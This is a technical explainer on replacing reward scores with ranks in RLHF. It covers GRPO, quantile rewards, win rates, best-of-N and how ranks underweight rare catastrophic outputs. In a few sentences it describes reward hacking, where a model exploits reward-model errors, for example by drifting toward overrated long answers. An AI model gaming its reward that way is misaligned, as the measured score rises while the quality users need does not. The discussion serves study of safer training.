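# What is lost when reward scores are replaced by ranks in reinforcement learning from feedback

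## How a reward score becomes a rank

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it when nobody can write a rule for a good output but people can tell a better one from a worse one, as with a summary or a reply to someone panicking before a presentation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and use them to train a separate reward model, which gives any output a numerical score. Finally, the language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The judgements can also come from another AI model, with the rest of the procedure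 unchanged.

Some developers train only on where that score ranks among the scores of other outputs to the same prompt, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one. This protects training from the arbitrary scales that reward models use. It also removes information that could matter in at least three cases: when one output is far worse than the rest, when a model has become good enough to beat nearly everything in the comparison, and when developers subtract a penalty from the score to keep the model safe.

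### What a score means

Most reward models learn from pairs. A person sees two outputs to one prompt and picks the better, and the training procedure fits scores to a large collection of such choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Here $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the scores of the two outputs. If the scores are equal, each output has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring output's chance is about 52% with a gap of 0.1 points, about 73% with a gap of 1 point, and near certainty with a gap of 10 points. As Lambert points out, only differences between scores matter in this formula, so adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. Since people compare outputs to the same prompt, the constant can differ between prompts, and a score of 3 on one prompt need not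 mean the same quality as a score of 3 on another. From here on, "magnitude" refers to the size of the gaps between scores, as opposed to the order of the scores.

A language model in training is called a policy in the reinforcement-learning literature, because it assigns a probability to every possible output. The model from which training starts, and to which developers hold it close, is the reference policy. The standard objective for a prompt $x$ is

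$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $y$ is an output, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy. The first term is the average score. The second is the KL penalty, named after Kullback and Leibler: it takes the logarithm of how much likelier each output has become than it was under the reference policy, and averages this over the outputs that the trained model now produces. An output that has become ten times as likely contributes about 2.3.

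*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that a model trained on the learned score alone may exploit the reward model's errors. If the reward model overrates long answers, the language model drifts towards long answers. This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward goes up but the quality it should measure does not. The weight β sets how many points of reward are subtracted per unit of KL, so the penalty's relative strength depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten without changing β makes the penalty a tenth as strong relative to the reward.

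### From scores to advantages

Training does not act on the score directly. It first converts the score of each sampled output into an advantage, a signed number that determines whether the update makes the output likelier or less likely, and how strongly. The conversion needs a baseline, some idea of what an ordinary output to this prompt would have scored. An older algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), gets it from an extra neural network about as large as the language model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), dropped that network. GRPO samples a group of $G$ outputs to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

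$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

This step is group normalisation. *COPO* (2025) summarises the method as making outputs above the group's average more likely and outputs below it less likely. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. *MedLoc-R1* (2026) calculates the standard deviation in the denominator with a divisor of $G$, the group size. Using $G-1$ instead makes every advantage slightly smaller in magnitude.

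A recent copy of the model in training generates each group of outputs. This copy is separate from the reference policy, which in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) stays frozen at the starting point and is used only in the KL penalty. The same paper notes a weakness of learning from the spread of scores within a group. When a reward function gives most outputs in a group the same score, their advantages go towards zero and the model learns little from the prompt, even if most of the outputs were wrong.

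### The rank reward

The rank reward replaces the score $r$ of an output by the probability that an output sampled from the reference policy would score at most $r$:

$$F(r) = \Pr_{y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left( r(x,y') \le r \right)$$

An output with a rank reward of 0.9 scores at least as well as nine in ten reference outputs for the same prompt. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) calls this number the quantile reward. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar number, the calibrated reward, which counts a tie as half a win. The two definitions agree for finely graded scores but differ for coarse ones. If an answer can only pass or fail a test and 60% of reference answers pass, a passing answer has a rank of 1 under the first definition and 0.7 under the second.

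Nobody can compute $F$ exactly, because a language model can produce far too many outputs to score them all. Developers estimate it. They draw $n$ reference samples for each prompt, score them with the reward model, and count:

$$\hat F(r) = \frac{\text{number of reference samples that score at most } r}{n}$$

The count is a whole number from 0 to $n$, so the estimate can take only $n+1$ values (half-wins for ties would add values in between). With one reference sample, the rank reward is either 0 or 1, and with four it moves in steps of a quarter.

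Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference samples per prompt. Balashankar and colleagues used 100, and also give a bound on the error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate for every possible output lies within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the true rank. At 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.14 for 100 samples and 0.30 for 20, and halving it takes four times as many samples. This is the worst-case error, and it may not matter much for an output in the middle of the range. At the two ends, the coarse steps between possible estimates are a more serious limit. A hundred samples will rarely separate an output that beats 99.9% of reference outputs from one that beats all of them, since in most draws both get an estimated rank of exactly 1.

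Balashankar and colleagues prove that two properties follow from the definition. First, if no two outputs share a score, the rank rewards of reference outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for any prompt and reward model. Second, the average rank reward of a trained model's outputs is its win rate against the reference policy, which is the probability that one of its outputs outscores a reference output to the same prompt, counting ties as half-wins.

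The methods so far compare an output with samples from a fixed model. The alternative is to rank the outputs in the current training group against each other. The two methods behave differently as training goes on.

Developers can generate and score a fixed reference set once, before training, and the rank reward then measures how far the model has improved on its starting point. But if the model improves enough, nearly all of its outputs will score higher than nearly all of the reference samples. Its rank rewards then cluster near 1, and further improvement barely changes them. Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge this kind of saturation as a limitation of their method and suggest replacing the reference policy with a newer one from time to time.

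Ranks within the group have no such ceiling, because the outputs being compared improve along with the model. Every group has a best and a worst output, however good the group is overall. But a rank within the group doesn't measure absolute progress. It depends on the other outputs in the group, so the same mediocre answer can rank first in a weak group and last in a strong one.

### Eight answers to one prompt

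Suppose a model gives eight answers to one prompt, and the reward model scores them 3.0, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 1.5, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9. The last answer is merely dull. Now suppose the first seven answers are the same, but the last one is dangerous and scores −40.

For ranks within the group, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, give a simple recipe. The best output gets an advantage of +2, the worst gets −2, and the others take evenly spaced places in between. The output in place $k$ from the top receives

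$$A = 2 - (k-1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}$$

which for eight outputs makes each step about 0.57. The table sets these values beside those of group normalisation.

| Answer | Score | Rank advantage, both versions | Group normalisation, dull last answer | Group normalisation, dangerous last answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | +2.00 | +1.99 | +0.46 |
| 2 | 2.1 | +1.43 | +0.61 | +0.40 |
| 3 | 2.0 | +0.86 | +0.46 | +0.39 |
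| 4 | 1.9 | +0.29 | +0.31 | +0.38 |
| 5 | 1.5 | −0.29 | −0.31 | +0.35 |
| 6 | 1.2 | −0.86 | −0.77 | +0.33 |
| 7 | 1.0 | −1.43 | −1.07 | +0.32 |
| 8 | 0.9 or −40 | −2.00 | −1.23 | −2.64 |

The rank advantages are identical in the two versions, so training discourages the dangerous answer just as strongly as it would the dull one.

With group normalisation, the advantage of the last answer does change, from −1.23 to −2.64. But its extreme score also puts the other seven advantages close together, between about 0.32 and 0.46, so training now encourages the second-worst answer almost as much as the best. Answers 5, 6 and 7, which training would have discouraged in the first version, become more likely in the second.

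The formula also limits how negative an advantage can be. In a group of eight, no advantage can fall below −√7, or about −2.65, and a score of −40 already comes within a hundredth of that. If the reward model had given the dangerous answer −4,000 instead, its advantage would hardly have changed. (The limit is lower for larger groups, at about −7.9 for 64 outputs.) So GRPO, which people often contrast with ranking, also loses most of the information about how much worse an answer is once its score is far below the others in its group.

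Ranking against a fixed reference set has a similar effect. Suppose the eight scores of the first version are the reference scores. A new answer with a score of 1.95 gets a rank of 5/8, while answers with scores of 3.1 and 30 both get 1. A dull answer at 0.9 gets 1/8 and a dangerous one at −40 gets 0, so their ranks differ by one eighth, the same as the ranks of answers at 2.0 and 2.1.

### What a rank discards

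The most visible loss is the size of the gaps between outputs. In the example, answer 1 leads answer 2 by 0.9 points, and answer 2 leads answer 3 by 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people would choose answer 1 over answer 2 about 71% of the time, and answer 2 over answer 3 about 52% of the time. Ranking turns both leads into the same step of 0.57, so it shrinks large gaps and stretches small ones. Choi and colleagues consider the stretching a benefit, arguing that small differences in score can still be reliable about which answer is better, but ranking also enlarges small differences that are only noise.

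Ranking also discards the unit of the score. Balashankar and colleagues prove that the rank reward stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, such as doubling them, cubing them or taking their exponentials. A five-point deduction therefore no longer has a fixed effect. It may move an output from the highest rank to the lowest on one prompt and leave its rank unchanged on another. Ranking also has a practical benefit, because β no longer depends on the reward model's scale. Matrenok and colleagues note that developers can therefore compare values of β across tasks.

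A less obvious loss is how much more is at stake on one prompt than on another. If the reference outputs for one prompt all score between 0.9 and 1.1, and those for another score between −40 and 3, their rank rewards are still spread evenly from 0 to 1 on both prompts. Moving from the bottom of that range to the top raises the model's reward by one point, whether the choice is between two phrasings or between help and harm.

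Group normalisation already discards the unit of the scores and how much is at stake on each prompt. If all the scores on one prompt are multiplied by ten, their standard deviation also grows tenfold, so the advantages do not change. Group normalisation does keep the relative sizes of the gaps between scores within a group, which ranking discards. An experiment that compares in-group ranking with GRPO can therefore test the effect of losing those gaps (combined with the effect of a different overall size of the advantages), but not the effect of losing the difference in stakes between prompts. Testing that requires a comparison with raw scores.

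Developers accept these losses mainly because raw scores are hard to compare. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) use the same transformation in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* to decide how many answers a system should generate, and they observe that reward scales differ arbitrarily between prompts, between language models and between reward models. Balashankar and colleagues plotted their own reward model's scores for 100 reference answers to each of ten prompts against the answers' ranks, and found that the relation varied from prompt to prompt. If a developer trains on raw scores, prompts with a wide spread of scores dominate the updates, even though the spread may be an accident of scale. Ranks avoid this by putting every prompt on the same scale.

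That argument is weaker where scores already share a scale. Jacobson and colleagues give the example of mathematics and coding, where the reward measures correctness and means the same thing on every prompt. Ranking those scores changes the goal from average accuracy to doing well relative to other answers to the same prompt. For scores learned from preferences, Choi and colleagues add that a reward model is more reliable for comparing two answers than for measuring how good either one is. This claim goes somewhat beyond what the training formula implies. Bradley–Terry ties each gap between scores to a rate of preference, so a gap of 2 points predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time, which can be tested against their actual choices.

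## What theory says about the objective

Replacing reward scores with ranks changes the quantity that training maximises, and a few lines of algebra are enough to derive the new quantity.

### The average rank is a win rate

The link between the average rank and the win rate takes one line to derive. Averaging the rank reward over the outputs $y$ of a policy $\pi$, with $y'$ standing for a reference output, gives

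$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[F(r(x,y))\right] = \Pr_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left( r(x,y') \le r(x,y) \right)$$

The right-hand side is the probability that the trained model's answer to a prompt scores at least as well as the reference model's. If ties never happen, this is the win rate against the reference model, and it starts at one half because the two models are identical when training begins.

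The same expression shows that applying a strictly increasing function to the scores doesn't change the objective, because each comparison still has the same winner. Two reward models that rank all outputs in the same order therefore give the same objective, even if they disagree greatly about how bad the worst outputs are.

With the KL penalty, the objective is the win rate minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) compare this with the usual objective based on average score. They consider the win-rate version a closer match to common benchmarks and note that it needs no reward model if some other judge can compare two outputs.

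The rank reward counts an output as a full win even when it leads by only 0.1 points, although people would prefer that output only slightly more than half the time. It therefore measures how often the trained model's outputs score higher than the outputs they are compared with, which can differ from how often people would prefer them.

### A reward with flat ends

$F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the reference scores, so its slope is their density:

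$$\frac{dF}{dr} = p_{\mathrm{ref}}(r)$$

A higher score raises an output's rank by the fraction of reference samples it overtakes. Suppose the reference scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Raising an output's score from 0 to 0.1 increases its rank by about 0.04. Raising it from 3 to 3.1, or from −3.1 to −3, increases the rank by only about 0.0004, so the rank reward is nearly flat at both ends of the distribution.

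If the reference density has a single peak, $F$ is S-shaped, getting steeper up to the peak and shallower after it. Economists read the curvature of a utility function as an attitude to risk. Where the curve gets steeper, an even gamble between two outcomes is worth more than getting their midpoint for certain, and where it gets shallower, the gamble is worth less.

A language model that samples its answers is itself a gamble over scores. Compare a model that always scores −2 with one that scores −3 half the time and −1 the other half. Their average scores are equal, so an objective based on raw scores treats them alike. Their average ranks are 0.023 and 0.080, so the erratic model earns more than three times as much. Among good answers the order reverses: a model that always scores 2 has an average rank of 0.977, and one that alternates between 1 and 3 has 0.920. Training on ranks is thus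 risk-seeking about bad outputs and risk-averse about good ones. (A reference policy that sometimes refuses and sometimes answers in full may have two peaks, in which case the pattern appears twice.)

The rank reward is still a coherent goal. *Expected Utility Without Utility* (Castagnoli and LiCalzi, 1996) interprets the expected utility of a gamble as the probability that it beats an independent gamble. A bounded, increasing utility function, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, has the shape of a cumulative distribution function, so it corresponds to some random benchmark. The rank reward is the special case in which the benchmark is a reference output.

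The special case is odd because its benchmark comes from the reference policy. A fund manager whose clients leave if the fund falls behind an index has a reason to care about beating that index and little else. But the harm done by a bad answer doesn't depend on how often an earlier model gave answers of similar quality. A developer who trains on ranks therefore adopts an attitude to risk that is a by-product of the reference policy.

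The shape of the curve matters only because training cannot choose outputs freely. If it could, it would always choose the highest-scoring output, which maximises the average score, the average rank and the average of any other increasing function of the score. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove a result of this kind for preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The KL penalty is the restriction on training that is best understood in theory.

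### The best policy under a KL penalty

For any reward $R$, the policy that maximises average reward minus the KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The optimal policy multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Dividing by the partition function $Z(x)$, which is the average of $\exp(R/\beta)$ over reference outputs, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

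With raw scores, nobody can estimate that average well, because a few extremely high scores dominate it. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that for normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and β at 0.1, a reasonable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples per prompt. With ranks, no estimate is necessary. The ranks of reference outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right)$$

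and the optimal policy is the reference probability times $\exp(F/\beta)/Z$. The value of $Z$ is the same for every prompt, every reward model and every reference policy, provided that scores are fine-grained enough to treat as continuous. Matrenok and colleagues built their training method on this. Since they know $Z$, they know how much likelier or less likely each output should become, and can train the model towards that target from one output at a time, without pairing it with another.

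At β = 0.1, $Z$ is about 2,200. The best possible output becomes ten times as likely, and the worst becomes about 2,200 times less likely. Only reference outputs ranked above 0.77, the top 23%, gain probability. At β = 0.01, this threshold rises to 0.95.

These factors have limits that do not depend on the scores. No output can become more than about $1/\beta$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy. At β = 0.1, even a superb answer that the reference policy produces once in a million attempts will appear at most about ten times in a million under the optimum. Raw scores have no such limit. At the same β, an answer that scores 10 points above another gains on it by a factor of $e^{100}$, which is enough to make a one-in-a-million answer the usual one. The same happens if the answer leads only because the reward model has overrated it by 10 points.

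### Why the logarithm of the rank gives best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling needs no training. The system draws $N$ outputs from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. If there are no ties, a given output $y$ comes back when one of the $N$ draws is $y$ and the other $N-1$ all score lower. Balashankar and colleagues give the resulting distribution:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}}(y \mid x) = N\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, F(r(x,y))^{N-1}$$

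Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, as ranking does. A proof in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) relies on a related fact. Best-of-N returns the top score in any fixed set of draws, so no other way of choosing from the same draws can give a higher value of a non-decreasing function of the score.

If the reward is the logarithm of the rank, the factor $\exp(\ln F/\beta)$ simplifies to $F^{1/\beta}$, and the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} F^{1/\beta}$. This is the best-of-N distribution with $N = 1/\beta + 1$, so β = 0.1 gives best-of-11.

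Two methods use this correspondence to get best-of-N quality from a single output. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains the model to match the best-of-N distribution. Its loss combines the KL divergences in both directions, so that the model covers the good outputs without producing many that best-of-N would rarely select. It also repeats the process against a reference that is updated as the model improves. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar objective by treating the best-of-N distribution as a target for approximate statistical inference.

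The win rate of best-of-N follows from a symmetry. Put the $N$ draws together with the one reference output that they compete against. All $N+1$ come from the same model, so each is equally likely to be the best, and the lone competitor wins with probability $1/(N+1)$. Best-of-N therefore has a win rate of

$$\frac{N}{N+1}$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\ln(N F^{N-1})$ over the outputs that best-of-N returns. Their ranks have density $N u^{N-1}$, under which the average of $\ln u$ is $-1/N$, so

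$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Training on the plain rank reward gives the policy with the highest win rate for its KL divergence, because the objective is the trade-off between the two. The table compares best-of-N with this policy at equal win rates.

| $N$ | Win rate | KL divergence of best-of-N | Smallest possible KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.193 | 0.173 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.636 | 0.617 |
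| 9 | 90.0% | 1.308 | 1.303 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 3.615 | 3.615 |

Best-of-2 moves about 12% further from the reference policy, measured in KL divergence, than is necessary for its win rate, and from best-of-9 onwards the excess is below half a percent. This agrees with earlier work by Gui and colleagues, cited by Yang and colleagues, which found that best-of-N with a suitable $N$ approximately maximises the win rate minus the KL penalty. Using the plain rank as the reward therefore gives almost the same optimum as using its logarithm.

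### How far the choice of function matters

Matrenok and colleagues prove a more general version in an appendix, where the reward is $f(F)$ for some strictly increasing function $f$ of the rank $F$. When β is small, the optimal policy puts nearly all of its probability on outputs whose ranks are within a few multiples of β of 1. A smooth $f$ is almost a straight line over such a short range, so only its slope at rank 1 still matters. A developer can cancel a difference in slope by changing β. For instance, the squared rank has a slope of 2 at rank 1, so using it with β = 0.02 has nearly the same effect as using the plain rank with β = 0.01. After this adjustment, the KL divergence between the optimal policies for any two such functions is of order β or smaller.

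The proof assumes that the scores are continuous and that $f$ is smooth, finite at every rank from 0 to 1, and still rising at rank 1. The theorem does not cover the logarithm, which falls to minus infinity at rank 0, but the comparison can be calculated directly. At β = 0.1, the KL divergence from the plain-rank optimum to best-of-11 is about 0.035, and their win rates are 90.0% and 91.7%, respectively.

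Raw scores are a more important exception. If the reference scores are normally distributed, the raw score is an increasing function of the rank, but it grows without limit as the rank approaches 1. The theorem therefore doesn't show that ranks and raw scores lead to the same policy, and in general they don't. With normal scores, if both methods are allowed a KL divergence of 1.31 from the reference policy, the optimum for raw scores has an average score 1.62 standard deviations above the reference average and a win rate of 87%. Best-of-9, which is almost the optimum for ranks, averages 1.49 standard deviations above and wins 90% of the time. Each method does modestly better on its own measure. With thin-tailed scores like these, discarding magnitude loses little at the optimum, and the case for keeping it rests mostly on heavy-tailed scores.

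A parallel result applies to training in rounds, where each round draws from the model that the previous round produced. Yang and colleagues show that repeated best-of-N converges to the equilibrium of a game in which two policies each try to maximise the average log-rank of their outputs against the other's. They prove that the distance between this equilibrium and the one for the plain win rate shrinks exponentially as β goes to zero. However, the bound is weak for language models. Its exponent contains the reference policy's probability of giving one of the highest-scoring outputs. If that probability is one in a million, the exponential barely shrinks until β is below about one in four million. The bound also grows with the number of possible outputs. They checked the result numerically on contextual bandits, which are small decision problems with a short list of possible actions.

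Objectives that share an optimal policy may also behave differently during training. Matrenok and colleagues report that the log-rank did slightly worse than the plain rank in preliminary experiments. They attribute such differences to the course of training, since models rarely reach the optimum.

### Whether win rate is the right target

Zhang and Ranganath offer the most systematic argument for judging a model by its win rate. They start from what a preference dataset contains: a prompt, two outputs, and a label for the one that people chose. They then set two conditions for measuring how good a model is. In the simplest case, with one prompt, one possible output and one possible opponent, the measure must rise with the probability that people prefer the output to the opponent. In every other case, it must average over such simple cases in proportion to how often each prompt, output and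 opponent occurs. They prove that only one family of measures satisfies both conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y,\,y_0}\left[\, h\big(P(y \text{ beats } y_0 \mid x)\big) \,\right]$$

where $y_0$ is the opponent's output and $h$ is any strictly increasing function. Leaving the probability unchanged gives the ordinary win rate.

The theorem supports ranking less than it seems to, because the family includes the average raw score. Take $h$ to be the logit, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the logit of the probability equals the gap between the two scores, and the average gap is the average score minus a constant, as Zhang and Ranganath point out. The theorem therefore permits both the win rate and the average score, and a developer still has to choose $h$. With the ordinary win rate, an improvement from 50% to 60% counts as much as one from 89% to 99%. With the logit,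 the second improvement counts about six times as much.

The rank reward belongs to the family only if preferences are deterministic, meaning that everyone always picks the same output from a given pair. Its $h$ jumps from 0 to 1 as the probability of winning passes 50% and is flat everywhere else, so it isn't strictly increasing.

A more specific argument for the ordinary win rate is that it limits the effect of unanimous data, because the probability of winning cannot exceed 1. The logit has no upper limit, so if all three annotators prefer the same output, the best-fitting score gap is infinite, and no fixed value of β can hold the model near the reference policy. Azar and colleagues' Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses the untransformed probability as its objective. Balashankar and colleagues show that training on the rank reward under a KL penalty solves the same problem when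 the reward model acts as the judge. Zhang and Ranganath, however, do not count IPO among the methods that directly optimise win rate, because its training loss uses a fixed set of comparisons, which may not reflect the model's current outputs.

Their experiments suggest that the choice of $h$ may matter less in practice than in theory. They trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on two preference datasets, with the unchanged probability, its logarithm and its logit as rewards, and varied β and the source of the preference estimates. None of the three rewards was consistently best. How well a run had minimised its own training loss predicted its win rate better than the choice of reward did. However, every variant except the logit with a Bradley–Terry reward model, which used the output's own score, estimated the reward from a comparison with a single reference sample. Training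 was also erratic enough that some runs ended with win rates below 50%, so a moderate difference between the rewards could have gone unnoticed.

### Prompts with different stakes

Zhang and Ranganath's second condition weights prompts only by how often they occur, so it cannot account for the differences in stakes that ranking discards.

Training on ranks moves the policy equally far from the reference policy on every prompt, while training on raw scores moves it furthest where the scores differ most. With a KL penalty of weight β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the rank reward has a win rate of 90% and a KL divergence of 1.30 on every prompt. Balashankar and colleagues prove that neither number depends on the reward model or the reference policy. When raw scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the optimal policy has a KL divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so a prompt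 whose scores are ten times as spread out has a KL divergence a hundred times as large.

Whether the uneven allocation is better depends on what the spread in scores measures. In a reward model trained on comparisons, a large gap between two scores means people agree about which answer is better. For example, people may agree almost unanimously that one joke is funnier than another, but split 70 to 30 over two pieces of medical advice, one of which is dangerous in a way few notice. The raw scores would then direct most of the change to the joke. The objection to ranking is therefore strongest when the scores include information about stakes from another source, such as ratings of how severe a harm would be, and much weaker when they come from comparisons alone.

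Jacobson and colleagues describe a shift away from average accuracy as the goal for scores of correctness. When answers either pass or fail, whether this shift occurs depends on how the developer counts ties. If a tie is half a win, a pass is worth half a point more than a fail on every prompt, and average accuracy remains the goal. If a tie is a full win, the difference between a pass and a fail equals the reference policy's pass rate, so the hardest prompts, where there is most to learn, get the least weight. Solving a prompt that the reference policy solves 5% of the time adds only 0.05 to the reward, compared with 0.95 for a prompt that it solves 95% of the time.

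A developer can manually restore differences in stakes between prompts by multiplying the rank reward on each prompt by a weight $w$. This changes the optimal policy because it is equivalent to dividing β by $w$ on that prompt. But a higher weight makes every step in rank on the prompt more valuable by the same factor, including the steps between two harmless answers. Showing the model high-stakes prompts more often doesn't change the optimal policy on those prompts, because it scales their reward and KL penalty equally, though it can still help if prompts compete for the model's limited capacity.

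## What theory says about rare catastrophic outputs

Discarding magnitude matters most for the one answer in ten thousand that could get somebody killed. Ranks lie between 0 and 1, so even the worst output scores at most one point below the best. Weighting prompts cannot separate that answer from the others to the same prompt.

### A bound that does not depend on the cost

Take any policy $\pi$ and replace a fraction $p$ of its outputs with a catastrophic output $c$. Its average rank changes from $\mathbb{E}_\pi[F]$ to $(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[F] + p\,F(c)$, which is a fall of

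$$p\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[F] - F(c)\right) \le p$$

The inequality holds because the bracket contains the difference between two numbers from 0 to 1. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs therefore lowers the average rank by at most 0.0001, however low its score. With raw scores, the same calculation gives a fall of $p \times C$, where $C$ is the number of points by which the catastrophic output scores below the policy's average. The same failure lowers the average score by 0.001 points if $C$ is ten and by 1,000 points if $C$ is ten million.

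Because ranks cannot fall below 0, using them in place of scores can reverse the order of two policies. Suppose the reference scores for a prompt are uniform on 0 to 1. An output's rank then equals its score within that range and is 0 for any lower score. Policy A always scores 0.60, while policy B scores 0.70 in 99% of cases and −1,000 in the other 1%. A's average rank and average score are both 0.60, while B's average rank is 0.693 and its average score is about −9.3. Training on ranks therefore favours B, whereas training on raw scores favours A by a wide margin.

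Making B's failures worse would not change its average rank, but making them more frequent would. A would have the better average rank only if B failed more than once in seven outputs, whereas A has the better average score once B fails more than about once in 10,000. Win rates would not reveal the problem either, because B's output beats A's in 99% of direct comparisons.

The example leaves out the KL penalty, which gives only a little protection here. Suppose the reference policy produces a catastrophic output once in a million attempts, and training raises that to once in a hundred. This adds about 0.08 to the KL divergence, so at β = 0.1 the penalty increases by about 0.008, less than a tenth of B's advantage over A in average rank. The penalty depends on how much more likely the catastrophic output has become, regardless of how much harm it does.

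### What the optimum does to the worst outputs

In the two-policy example, B's good answers come only with its rare failures. A policy that could choose among individual outputs could keep B's answers at 0.70 and drop the failures, and the optimal policy under a KL penalty comes close to this. Even without information about severity, the 2,200-fold reduction for the lowest-ranked outputs at β = 0.1 means that a catastrophe the reference policy produces once in 10,000 attempts would occur once in 22 million.

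However, the optimum also reduces the probability of merely poor answers by a similar factor. An output that scores higher than 5% of reference outputs has its probability divided by about 1,340, so the catastrophe becomes only about 1.6 times rarer relative to that output. With raw scores, it could become much rarer relative to the same output.

Using the logarithm of the rank as the reward penalizes the lowest-ranked outputs much more heavily. Sessa and colleagues write that this reward "strongly encourages the model to avoid bad generations", and they conjecture that it also makes reward hacking less likely. The size of the effect can be derived from the link to best-of-N. Suppose a class of outputs has total probability $p$ under the reference policy, and every member scores below every output outside the class. Best-of-N returns a member only if all $N$ draws fall in the class, which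 happens with probability $p^N$. Amini and colleagues' exact formula for the best-of-N distribution gives the same result for a single worst output.

At β = 0.1, the optimal policy for training on the log-rank is the same as best-of-11 sampling. The table shows how often each optimal policy would produce an output from the worst class, assuming no two outputs share a score.

| Worst class under the reference policy | Optimum for the plain rank | Optimum for the log-rank |
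|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 in 22 million | 1 in $10^{44}$ |
| 1% | 1 in 210,000 | 1 in $10^{22}$ |
| 50% | 0.7% | 0.05% |
| 90% | 37% | 31% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% |

How strongly either optimum suppresses the class depends only on how rare the class is. The log-rank suppresses the worst 1% of answers to a prompt equally whether they are slightly clumsy or give instructions for a poison. If 99% of the reference policy's answers to a prompt are dangerous, nine in ten answers from either optimum are still dangerous, because the least dangerous of them rank above most other answers. With raw scores, a gap of just 2 points between the best dangerous answer and the worst safe one would bring the share of dangerous answers for the same prompt below one in a million at β = 0.1.

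A developer can improve the last two rows by training in rounds and making each round's result the next reference policy. For the plain rank, the share of dangerous answers then goes from 99% to 90%, then to 39%, then to 0.2%. (The model also moves further from its starting point each time, which is what the KL penalty was there to limit.)

The log-rank also penalizes the worst outputs much less when developers estimate it from samples. Sessa and colleagues used 16 reference samples per prompt during training. An output that scores below all 16 has an estimated rank of 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so the training code needs a lower limit. If the developer counts the new output among the samples, for instance, the lowest possible reward is the logarithm of 1/17, about −2.8. An output in the bottom few percent will then usually get the same reward as one in the bottom hundredth of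 a percent.

Rare failures count for more if the objective accounts for repeated sampling. Balashankar and colleagues study an attacker who draws $N$ outputs and uses the worst, and they adapt the rank reward to the win rate under this worst-of-N procedure. A failure with probability $p$ appears at least once in $N$ draws with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, which is at most $Np$. A one-in-10,000 failure can therefore lower this win rate by at most about 0.01 when the attacker draws 100 outputs, compared with 0.0001 for a single draw. The win rate still doesn't depend on how severe the failure is.

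How reassuring the table is about rare failures depends on whether training can separate them from good answers. A language model doesn't store a separate probability for each output, and one habit may produce both its better answers and its rare disasters. A readiness to answer instead of refusing is a plausible example. To the extent that training cannot reduce the disasters without losing the better answers, the choice is between A and B, and the bound by $p$ applies in full.

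### Failures that training rarely samples

The optimum also doesn't show how a model would reach it. In training, a model learns from outputs that are sampled and scored, and a catastrophic output may almost never be sampled. With a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 and groups of eight, about 8 groups in 10,000 contain a failure. Choi and colleagues sample eight answers to each of 128 prompts at every training step. If every prompt had that failure probability, about one step in ten would include a catastrophe, and a run of 250 steps would include about 26. Each would receive an advantage of −2. The worst answer in each of the roughly 32,000 other groups would receive the same advantage, even though it might be a summary with one clumsy sentence.

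Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, describe how bad outputs receive fewer direct updates as training succeeds. Standard reinforcement learning lowers the probability of a bad output directly only when the model samples it, and a better model samples bad outputs less often. The probability of an unsampled output can still fall indirectly, because other outputs gain probability or because an update on a similar output generalises.

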